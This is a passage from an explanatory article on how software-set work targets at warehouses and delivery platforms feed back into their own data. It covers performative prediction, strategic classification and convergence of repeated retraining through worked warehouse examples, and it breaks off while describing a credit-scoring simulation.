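# When AI systems set targets from the behaviour those targets produce

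## How a target becomes its own evidence

Food-delivery platforms use software to predict how long each delivery should take, and the prediction becomes the rider's deadline. Riders who miss the deadline can lose pay, so they hurry. The software then updates its predictions using these faster times, and the next deadline may be shorter. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020), a news report, describes this pattern at Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that then dominated food delivery in China. Riders raced to meet their delivery times, which were then cut in the next round.

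In a target-setting loop, a system sets a target, people adapt to it, and the system sets the next target from their adapted behaviour. This can happen wherever software both times people and sets their pace, whether they work in a warehouse, drive a delivery van or ride a scooter.

The loop is hard to challenge because the firm always has data to support its targets. In 2022, Amazon defended its warehouse goals as "based on what the majority of the team is actually accomplishing", the Lincoln Daily News reported in *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse*. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what the team would accomplish with lower goals or none, and a firm rarely has records of work under those conditions.

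### Algorithmic management and how common it is

Such targets are part of a wider practice called algorithmic management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the term as the use of software to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers traditionally did. The software may assign, time, monitor or evaluate work, or start a disciplinary process. It need not involve AI; a spreadsheet that averages last month's work rates would count.

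Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on who answers the survey. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms had any of fifteen kinds of tool. In the United States 90% had at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The list includes software that tracks work speed and software that sets workers' targets, the two tools a target-setting loop needs. But a firm that only uses software to schedule shifts also counts, and the OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth. For evaluation tools, a narrower group that covers targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards, the figures were 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan, but still about 90% in the United States.

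Employees report less algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, draws on a 2024 survey in which 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines their hours. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports 24% for schedules and 21% for tasks. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compared a Eurobarometer figure of 51.3% with another survey's 14.5% of firms and advised caution with all such numbers, since the surveys ask different people and count different things.

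None of these figures covers whether the software computes a new target from the pace that people kept under the old one, which is the most important point here. The tools for such a loop are common, but how often firms connect them into one is unknown. Eurofound did find that employees under algorithmic management more often say that performance targets determine how quickly they work. However, that is a correlation, and it would also appear if firms bought the software mainly for jobs that already ran to a tight pace.

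### The four parts of the loop

The loop starts with a rule that turns a prediction into a target, such as "the predicted average" or "the pace that three-quarters of the staff already reach". Workers get a single number to meet, along with whatever consequences follow if they miss it.

When a firm sets a target, some people work faster, some cut corners, some find a better way to do the job and some quit. Induced behaviour is what people do because a particular target is in force, as opposed to what they would do without it. The response map matches each possible target to the behaviour it induces. A firm sees only one point of the map at a time, the behaviour under the target it has set.

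The record then leaves out most of the information about how the work was done. A warehouse scanner logs that an item moved at 10:42, and a rider's phone logs when the meal reached the door. Neither device logs whether the worker skipped a drink of water or ran a red light.

The last part is the update, in which the software fits a new prediction to the record and passes it back to the rule. The record now reflects both the job and the old target, though it is easy to misread it as showing only how fast people can do the job.

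Computer scientists study this general pattern as performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults, so the bank's data now support the rating. Forecasts can also prevent the outcome they predict, as when a warning that a patient will probably return to hospital prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

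A work target is more like the bank's model, since a forecast of fast work tends to produce fast work. But workers aim at the forecast on purpose, and many will aim a little above it to be safe, whereas borrowers do not default in order to match the bank's forecast.

### A warehouse in numbers

Suppose a warehouse sets its hourly target at the average output that its software predicts. With no target, people handle 100 units an hour. Under a target of $T$, they average

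$$30 + 0.75T.$$

So each extra unit on the target draws three-quarters of a unit of extra work out of the average person. (The formula describes people who have a target somewhere near their usual pace. It does not cover the case of no target, and putting $T = 0$ into it gives a meaningless 30.)

The software starts with a sound prediction of 100, based on the days before there was a target. Once the target is 100, people average 105, because those who fear falling short leave themselves a margin. The software then predicts 105, and the warehouse makes that the new target.

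| Round | Target | Average output under that target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 105 | 108.75 |
| 3 | 108.75 | about 111.6 |

Nobody in this warehouse has decided to speed the work up. The software predicted 100, observed 105 and corrected an error of 5. That correction would be right for a rain forecast, which has no effect on the rain, but workers respond to the targets they are given.

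The increases are getting smaller, from 5 to 3.75 to about 2.8, but every target so far is higher than the one before. Where does the climb end, and if it does stop, can people keep up that pace for years? The formula doesn't include how much strain a human back can take, so answering the second question requires other information.

Economists have known about a related problem since 1975, when Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The blunter, popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Units per hour measured how fast people could comfortably work until it became a target. Now it also reflects how hard they are pushing, and the system uses that combined figure to set the next target.

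### Three reasons a target tightens

A target can rise from 100 to 105 for reasons unrelated to each other, and people who argue about work rates are often thinking of different ones.

The work may have become easier. If engineers move the fast-selling goods closer to the packing stations, workers walk less and can handle 105 units with the effort that 100 used to take. Raising the target to 105 then doesn't require them to work harder.

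Or people may be taking more risks or straining themselves more to meet the target. They reach 105 by lifting heavy boxes alone and working through their breaks. The output record looks the same as it would with better shelving, and the harm appears elsewhere, perhaps months later, as an injury.

A manager may also have chosen the target, for example by adding five percent for the holiday season to the software's prediction of 100. The rule for calculating a target can also involve a choice. Alexsis Stephens, an Amazon human-resources director, told a New York court under oath that before the pandemic the company took its warehouse targets from the previous five weeks' rates, at a level that 75% of employees already met or exceeded, and could reset them more often if business need required (*Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, 2020). Somebody picked the five weeks and the 75%. If they had picked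 the level that half the employees met, the same data would have given a higher target.

In practice the reasons mix. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of delivery work in 2020, which Chuang (2020) translated into English, and it shows traces of them all. Meituan's engineers wrote that better dispatching let four riders carry what had taken five. Riders described going against the traffic to save minutes, and a station manager recalled three "speed up" notices from the platform between 2016 and 2019. Even the dispatching figure is ambiguous, since four riders who do the work of five may have better routes or may just be carrying more orders at once. The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with the magazine, so it had to describe the loop from the outside.

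The remedy depends on why the target is higher. If better equipment explains it, there may be nothing to fix. If strain explains it, the target should probably come down. If a manager chose it, at least someone can justify the choice or reverse it.

### Telling the reasons apart

Suppose two warehouses both record 105 units an hour, then 108.75, then about 111.6. In Warehouse A the work never changes, and people speed up according to the formula above. In Warehouse B people ignore the target, and better shelving happens to raise their comfortable pace by the same amounts. Both warehouses have the same targets and output in every round, so no analysis of those two columns can tell them apart. If someone removed the target, output would drop back to 100 in Warehouse A but stay at about 111.6 in Warehouse B.

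Most real workplaces lie somewhere between A and B. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe such cases by writing the data in round $t$ as a blend:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model in force, which in the warehouse amounts to the target. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that people produce in response to it, $P_t$ is data from causes that the model does not affect, and $\alpha_t$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, of those outside causes. Warehouse A has $\alpha_t = 0$ and Warehouse B has $\alpha_t = 1$. A firm observes the blend on the left-hand side but not $\alpha_t$, so it cannot tell how much of last quarter's gain came from its own target.

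Some gains occur without anyone changing pace. Fybish and Susnjak describe sampling loops, in which a system's decisions shrink one group until it drops out of the data. If a warehouse dismisses its slowest people, its average rises even though those who stay work exactly as before. Changes in measurement can also produce gains. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift in data can come from the population or from faults in the pipeline that prepares the data, and that a proper test of the model requires knowing which. If the firm calculates rates from the time spent on each item, a new scanner that starts the clock two seconds late would raise the recorded rate from 105 units an hour (about 34 seconds each) to about 111.5, which is nearly the whole rise in the table.

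Richer records help somewhat. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) presents simulations in which changes with different causes leave different patterns in the data. If a warehouse logged walking distances, better shelving would appear as shorter walks, while more units moved over the same distances would suggest a change in how people worked. The logs still could not show whether people had learned a neater technique or stopped checking loads before lifting them. A manager's decision would be recorded in emails and software settings, which workers and inspectors seldom see.

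A surer method is to change the prediction on purpose and watch what happens. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors, which raise an alarm when incoming data change, cannot tell whether the model caused the change. For some cases, their method replaces the model's predictions with ones assigned in a checkerboard pattern, swaps the pattern after a set time and tests whether the data change in response. It worked well on artificial data when the effect was strong or the trial long, but it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no effect. The team knew of no existing data set with a confirmed effect on which to test it.

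The warehouse equivalent would be to give comparable shifts different targets and then swap them. If output changes with the target, the target is driving the output. Amazon accidentally came close to such a test on 18 March 2020, when, according to Stephens, it stopped giving feedback and discipline over work rates so that staff could concentrate on distancing and hand-washing. Comparing output before and after that date might show how much of the old pace had depended on pressure, but only roughly, because the pandemic changed so much else about the work. Neither comparison would show whether the pace produced by the targets was safe. To judge that, a firm has to look at injuries, missed breaks and what workers themselves report.

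## How people respond to a rule that scores them

The warehouse formula, $30 + 0.75T$, describes how hard people work under each target but doesn't explain why. Strategic classification is an attempt to explain why. It is the study of decision rules applied to people who know the rule and spend effort or money changing their features to get a better result. A feature is any recorded fact that the rule uses, such as a credit history or a picking rate.

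*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school chose students on that basis, parents could buy books they never read, and the number of books would soon predict very little about how well a student would do.

They model the problem as a game. A designer publishes a rule $f$, which either accepts a person with features $y$, so that $f(y) = 1$, or rejects them, so that $f(y) = -1$. Someone with features $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$, and chooses the best response

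$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,[\,f(y) - c(x,y)\,].$$

People choose the features that leave them best off after subtracting the cost of changing. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection here, so people the rule would reject change only if they can get accepted at a cost below 2, and they make the lowest-cost change that achieves this. People the rule already accepts change nothing.

The designer wants to give people the results their original features deserve, so the designer works out how they will respond before choosing the rule. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The difficulty of the designer's problem depends on how much money or effort people need to change their features. If every set of features has a price, as a shelf of books does, and changing from one set to another costs the difference in price, then a single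 cut-off on price does as well as any more elaborate rule. If the amounts can follow any pattern, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

A best response is only one way to specify a response map. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that data can shift without anyone trying to game a measure, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes slow.

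### A threshold of 60

Suppose a warehouse promotes everyone whose monthly performance score reaches 60. Each extra point takes 2 units of effort, and each person considers promotion worth 10 units. Someone who would otherwise score 57 needs three more points, so they put in 6 units of effort for a promotion worth 10. For someone at 55, the effort required equals the promotion's worth, and for anyone lower it is greater. If people at 55 make the effort, everyone who would have scored from 55 up to 60 scores exactly 60.

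The firm may want to promote only people whose true score, the one they would get with no promotion at stake, is at least 60. It then has to set the threshold at 65. A person at 59 would now have to spend 12 and doesn't try. A person at exactly 60 can still get there, but must spend 10 to win something worth 10. (Hardt and colleagues assume that people who break even stay put, which would place the threshold slightly below 65.)

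The table assumes that true scores lie evenly between 40 and 80.

| Threshold | Who passes without a true score of 60 | Average cost of passing for people with a true score of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | People from 55 up to 60 | 0 |
| 62.5 | People from 57.5 up to 60 | about 0.31 |
| 65 | Nobody | 1.25 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 doesn't reduce the total effort people put into getting promoted. When the threshold is 60, people just below it put in an average of 5 units of effort each. When it is 65, they give up, and an equally large group just above 60 puts in an average of 5 units each. The firm has made its decisions more accurate by shifting this effort onto people who deserved promotion anyway.

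### Who pays for the accuracy

The last column of the table is what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the social burden. It is the average cost that people who deserve a positive result ($y = 1$) would have to pay to get one:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' : f(x')=1} c(x,x') \,\Big|\, y = 1\Big].$$

If a designer raises accuracy above what the ordinary threshold achieves, the social burden must rise too. The proof assumes that it takes more effort to move to features that make a person more likely to deserve acceptance, and none to move the other way. Under that assumption, any rule works like a threshold. More accuracy requires a higher threshold, which deserving people need more effort to meet.

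The theorem doesn't determine which threshold a firm should pick. A threshold of 62.5 eliminates half of the warehouse's mistaken promotions with a quarter of the burden, and Milli and colleagues argue that many institutions should choose an intermediate threshold like this one.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose each extra point takes 3 units of effort for workers with bad knees. With a threshold of 60, those among them who deserve promotion get it without extra effort, like other deserving workers. At 65, a worker with a bad knee and a true score of 60 would need 15 units of effort, so they give up a promotion they deserve. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap in burden between two such groups never shrinks as the threshold rises. They also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers.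 Raising the threshold for a loan therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups, even when an extra point was equally hard for everyone to gain.

Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually if people need time to learn how to beat a rule. The rise stops at 65 because the designer has a fixed idea of who deserves to pass, though from outside it might look like the warehouse target climbing from round to round. A loop that sets its target from the latest scores has no such fixed standard. Suppose five workers have true scores of 50, 57, 59, 64 and 70, which average 60. With a threshold of 60, the workers at 57 and 59 raise their scores to 60, the others stay where they are, and the average becomes 60.8. If the software uses that average as its next threshold, the threshold rises to 60.8, although no one has tried to score above 60.

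### Gaming and real improvement

In the promotion example, extra effort changes the score and nothing else that the firm cares about. Often, though, extra effort also produces something the firm wants, as when a worker moves 65 boxes instead of 60. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan object to treating every response to a rule as gaming, because a student who studies for a test is doing what the teacher hoped for.

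*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalises the distinction between improvement and gaming. It separates the rule's prediction from $Y$, the quality the designer wants to measure. A rule encourages improvement if $Y$ is higher on average after people respond than before. If people's scores rise and $Y$ doesn't, they are gaming the rule. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes them better engineers, but if good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without gaining any skill.

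For a work target, whether a change in behaviour counts as an improvement depends on what the firm chooses as $Y$. If $Y$ is the number of boxes moved this week, working through lunch is an improvement. If $Y$ is the number someone can move each week for ten years without getting hurt, working through lunch may lower it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels usually reflect the point of view of whoever operates the system.

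Their main theorem shows that anyone who reliably designs rules that bring about improvement must have solved a causal problem. Suppose a procedure always finds such a rule or correctly reports that none exists, and an employer knows that contributions and skill are directly linked but not which causes which. The employer could give the procedure a problem in which applicants can change only their contributions and the goal is to raise their skill. If the procedure finds a rule, contributions must cause skill; otherwise, skill must cause contributions. By repeating this for each linked pair of variables, the employer could work out the direction of every link, which observational data alone generally cannot reveal.

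Good rules are still possible, because experiments can supply the causal knowledge they need. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods that learn from people's responses to a series of published rules. A warehouse could do something similar by swapping targets between shifts. Guessing is riskier, because a plausible guess can be wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive.

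### When speed counts and care does not

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, not the activities. Suppose a warehouse records boxes moved and safety checks logged, and one unit of effort produces the following.

| Activity | Boxes moved | Checks logged |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 10 | 10 |
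| Hurried work | 12 | 0 |
| Ticking off checks without doing them | 0 | 15 |

If the firm scores only the number of boxes moved, a worker can replace one unit of careful work with five-sixths of a unit of hurried work, move just as many boxes, and use the remaining sixth to move more. The worker therefore puts no effort into careful work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this happens under every rule that never lowers the reward for a higher count and always gives some reward for a further increase, so raising or lowering the pay per box makes no difference.

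A fixed target can avoid that result because it gives no reward for exceeding it. If a worker with ten units of effort can move 100 boxes carefully, a target of 100 allows all the work to be done with care. At 105, the worker has to hurry for a quarter of that effort, at 110 for half, and at 120 for all of it. A loop that raises the target a little each round therefore reduces the amount of work that can be done carefully.

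Scoring the checks as well may help, but only if they are hard to fake. To match the results of one unit of careful work, a worker would now need five-sixths of a unit of hurrying plus two-thirds of a unit of false ticking, or 1.5 units in all. Careful work takes less effort, and the firm can get people to choose it by giving boxes and checks equal weight. But if a worker can falsely tick off 100 checks with one unit of effort, matching careful work takes only about 0.93 units, and people again stop working carefully whatever weights the firm chooses.

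This model has a fixed budget, so it cannot show people exhausting themselves. It also leaves out their own interest in staying safe. An older economics paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, has room for both. It covers jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simplified version, a worker chooses how much effort to put into speed $s$ and care $k$, and the strain depends on the total, $s + k$. Each unit of speed brings a reward $b$, which may be pay or a lower risk of dismissal. No one scores care, but the worker values it for its own sake. At level $k$, a little more care is worth $10 - k$ per unit, so its value starts at 10 and falls steadily as care increases.

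Moving effort from care to speed leaves the total strain unchanged, so the worker keeps moving it until both are worth the same:

$$10 - k = b.$$

The worker puts 6 units into care when $b$ is 4, 3 units when $b$ is 7, and none when $b$ is 10. A higher $b$ also makes more total strain worthwhile, so the worker tries harder overall while taking less care.

This formally links work targets to harm. Care can mean lifting with a colleague, stopping for water or waiting at a red light, and pressure to work fast draws effort away from all of these. Riders who run a red light also endanger pedestrians, whose safety they may give little weight. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs the unmeasured task done may do better to weaken the reward for the measured one, and in some cases to pay a fixed wage.

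The result depends on speed and care competing for effort. Sometimes they go together, as when a tidy workspace is both safer and quicker to work in. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule scores only a symptom of quality and still brings real improvement, because changing the symptom together with its cause takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. We can't tell from the models which case applies to a particular warehouse or delivery route.

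### Rules that people have to guess

All of this assumes that people know the rule. Many firms keep theirs secret, partly to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the results. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues studied what happens when people respond to their best guess at the rule.

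In the promotion example, suppose the firm sets the threshold at 65, keeps it secret, and counts on people with true scores from 60 up to 65 to raise their scores to 65. If they all guess that the threshold is 64, those below 64 raise their scores only to 64, the rest do nothing, and they all fail. If they guess 66 instead, only people from 60 up to 61 fail, because 66 seems out of reach, while many of the others do more than they needed to.

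Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the extra error a designer makes because people respond to a guess at the rule instead of the real rule. They measured it on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender, with simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. When applicants saw only a few results, the extra error was about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified applicants were rejected although they would have been accepted under a public rule. The extra error was still about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 results. In one case, an applicant would have been accepted with her original features, but she changed them because most of her contacts had been turned down, and she was rejected. The price of opacity can also be negative, since wrong guesses sometimes cancel the designer's own mistakes.

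New employees with few colleagues to ask are in a similar position to the poorly connected applicants. A delivery rider can see the deadline on the screen, but may not know how much a late delivery will affect future orders. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question of wanted and unwanted effort to people who may not fully understand the rule or know which of their efforts produce results.

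Publishing a rule in full can also cause problems. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, studied rules with added constraints meant to treat groups fairly. In their model, hiding the constraints makes it harder for people to adapt, and fewer qualified people get through. But publishing them can let better-off people exploit them and leave the groups further apart than before. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints and letting people learn from experience which one applies. Their analysis covers only the fairness constraints, so it does not support hiding a work target.

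### People who do not weigh costs this way

The best-response formula also assumes that people weigh gains and losses correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices under risk. In this model, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point and give too much weight to small probabilities.

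A designer who expects people to be rational can then set the threshold too high or too low. Suppose effort feels twice as hard to people as it really is. In the promotion example, they will make up at most 2.5 points instead of 5. With the threshold at 65, everyone with a true score from 60 up to 62.5 gives up and misses a promotion they deserve. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence, because the designer has guarded against gaming that doesn't occur. Under-defence occurs when people do more than the designer expected. If fear of being passed over makes promotion feel worth 16, they will make up as many as 8 points, and someone with a true score of 57 gets through.

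Loss aversion can make people try harder or less hard, depending on whether rejection or effort feels like the loss. When a work target comes with a threat of dismissal, rejection seems more likely to feel like the loss, at least among people who think they can meet the target. That would help explain the safety margin in the warehouse example. Under the basic formula, nobody aims above a threshold they are sure of reaching, because the extra effort earns nothing, but frightened people may do so anyway.

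### Who leads and who follows

In every example so far, the designer moves first and people respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write emails that get past it. But if the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter adjusts to each week's emails before the spammers change them again. The spammers then do best by choosing emails with that adjustment in mind, which makes them the leaders and the company the follower.

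Both the designer and the people being scored can be better off when the people lead. In one example, a designer predicts an outcome by linear regression, and everyone can shift their features by up to 2 units to get a higher prediction. When the designer leads, people shift by the full 2 units, and the designer protects the model by giving the features less weight. When people lead, they foresee this and shift by only 1 unit. Their predicted outcomes are then 25% higher, and the part of the designer's error that comes from the shifting falls by more than a third. The example is quite special, though, because the regression has no constant term, so the designer can't subtract a shift that everyone makes.

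A system that retrains daily, while workers take weeks to change their habits, is a fast follower in this sense. In principle, the workers should then consider the target their present pace will lead to, not just today's target. But Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as a single player, and one worker has much less influence. In a warehouse of 500 people, someone who slows down by 10 boxes an hour lowers the average by only 0.02 boxes an hour and faces the warning alone. Learning to lead also takes time. The team's simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, whereas a worker who adjusts once a week gets about 50 rounds a year.

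If the system is retrained often, workers may also be responding to targets that have already changed. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and react to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule raises the limit on how many mistakes the designer might make, and can raise it more when people give older rules more weight.

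Workers can make the system respond to them if they coordinate, as ride-hailing drivers have done by logging off together until fares rose. A single worker can also do this if the software sets each person's target from their own record, because holding back effort now may keep their next target down. Otherwise, workers can only respond to each target as it arrives.

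## When retraining on changed behaviour settles

If workers can only respond to each target as it arrives, the targets may level off or keep climbing, depending mostly on how much their behaviour changes when the target does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which the process settles, and most later work builds on its definitions.

### Stable and optimal points

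As before, $\theta$ is the model in force (in the warehouse, the target) and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that people produce under it. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits a data point $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A firm that simply retrains does not minimise this quantity. It takes the data from the last round as given and fits the best model to them:

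$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of repeated retraining "repeated risk minimization". A performatively stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. A performatively optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk.

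A stable point is much easier to recognise than an optimal one, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. A firm can check for stability by putting a model into use, refitting it to the new data and seeing whether it gets the same model back. To confirm that a model is optimal, the firm would have to know how well every alternative would do on the data its own use would produce.

### The convergence theorem

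The theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|_2.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one data set into the other. If a target rises by one unit and everyone works half a unit faster, the data have moved by 0.5.

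The strong convexity constant $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves. When $\gamma$ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model, so a small change in the data barely moves that model. The joint smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes, so if $\beta$ is large, a small change in the data can change the slope a lot.

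Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining gives after a round with $\theta$ in force. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|_2.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining brings any two models closer together, so it converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. It converges at a linear rate, meaning the gap to the stable point shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round.

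The proof is easiest to follow when the model is a single number. $G(\theta')$ is the best fit to the data from $\theta'$, so the average loss on those data has a slope of zero there. If the model changes from $\theta'$ to $\theta$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon|\theta - \theta'|$, so the slope at $G(\theta')$ changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon|\theta - \theta'|$. Strong convexity means the slope grows by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The new minimum, $G(\theta)$, must therefore lie within $\varepsilon(\beta/\gamma)|\theta - \theta'|$ of the old one. When $\varepsilon(\beta/\gamma)$ is less than 1, $G$ shrinks distances by at least that factor, so by the Banach fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and applying $G$ repeatedly leads to it.

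### The warehouse settles at 120

Suppose the warehouse software uses half the squared error, $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is a worker's hourly output. The slope of this loss is $\theta - y$, which changes by one unit when either number does, so $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The best fit is the average output. If everyone works 0.75 units faster for each extra unit on the target, $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and the theorem applies. The stable point is the target that equals the output it produces:

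$$\theta = 30 + 0.75\,\theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{30}{1-0.75} = 120.$$

The first target, 100, is 20 units below the settling point of 120. The gap shrinks by a quarter every round, to 15, then 11.25, then about 8.4, and after eleven updates the target is within one unit of 120. A target that started at 140 would fall towards 120 in the same way. The target therefore settles at a pace that no manager chose, a fifth faster than people work without a target.

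It is hard to predict from the first update where a rising target will stop. Suppose four warehouses each record an output of 105 under a target of 100, but their workers differ in how strongly they respond to a further increase in the target.

| Extra output per extra unit on the target | Third target | Where the target settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 107.5 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 108.75 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 109.5 | 150 |
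| 1 | 110 | Nowhere |

The third targets are within 2.5 units of each other, although one warehouse is heading for 110 and another for 150.

In principle, three targets are enough to tell these cases apart. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that for straight-line responses like this one, dividing one increase by the previous one gives the strength of the feedback. The warehouse target rose by 5 and then by 3.75, so the strength is $3.75/5 = 0.75$. The firm could use this to calculate the end point of 120 in the third round instead of waiting for workers to reach it.

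But the calculation can easily go wrong. If chance pushed the third target up to 109.5, the firm would estimate a feedback of 0.9 and an end point of 150. The method also assumes that nothing else is changing, and Hardt notes that it fails when outside conditions drift. In the earlier warehouse example, people ignored the target and better shelving raised their output by the same amounts, so the ratio is also 0.75 even though the true feedback is zero.

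Hardt's analysis also covers people who respond differently, and each has their own stable point if the software makes a separate prediction for each person. Workers who try harder to comply end up with higher targets. For example, a worker with a feedback of 0.5 would end up with a target of 110 and a colleague with a feedback of 0.9 would end up with 150, although both produced 105 under their first target.

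### A target that never settles

Now suppose people always work 5 units above the target. Output is $\theta + 5$, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the target rises by 5 with each update, reaching 200 after twenty. No stable point exists, because it would have to satisfy $\theta = \theta + 5$.

Perdomo and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that the limit on $\varepsilon$ cannot be relaxed. In the example, the outcome is always $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. When $\varepsilon = 1$, no stable point exists. When $\varepsilon$ is larger, one exists, but retraining moves away from it without limit unless it starts exactly there.

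Real workers have a maximum speed. If it is 160 units an hour, output and the target both stop rising there. This agrees with another of the paper's results, that at least one stable point exists when the possible models lie in a bounded range, the loss is convex and continuous, and the response has no jumps. In this warehouse, the stable point is the most people can physically do. The loop is a runaway, in which the target keeps tightening until a physical, legal or human limit stops it.

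The safety margin that people leave shrinks in one warehouse but not in the other. Under the formula $30 + 0.75T$, people work 5 units above a target of 100 and 2.5 units above a target of 110. At a target of 120 they leave no margin, so the target stops rising. In the runaway, people are as anxious to beat a target of 150 as a target of 100, so the margin never shrinks. This is plausible if people can lose their jobs for missing the target, at least until they begin to tire.

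### Jumps, straight lines and kinks

People may also give up on a target that seems hopeless. Suppose they produce 120 units under any target up to 110, but return to 100 under a higher one. Starting from 100, the target rises to 120, falls back to 100, and keeps alternating. No finite $\varepsilon$ describes this response, because an arbitrarily small increase past 110 changes output by 20 units. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

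The shape of the loss can also keep retraining from settling. If the loss is a straight line, $\gamma$ is zero and the best model usually lies at one end of the allowed range. In the paper's example, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is, although 0 is a stable point. If the loss has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly, no finite $\beta$ exists. In another example, which has such a loss, retraining alternates between 2 and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$.

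These are worst cases, and a loop that doesn't meet the conditions may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people. A lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to ten features and refitted it every round. The simulated borrowers could change three of the features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. To look less risky, the borrowers shifted each of these by $\varepsilon$ times the weight the model gave it, but their chance of repaying stayed the same.

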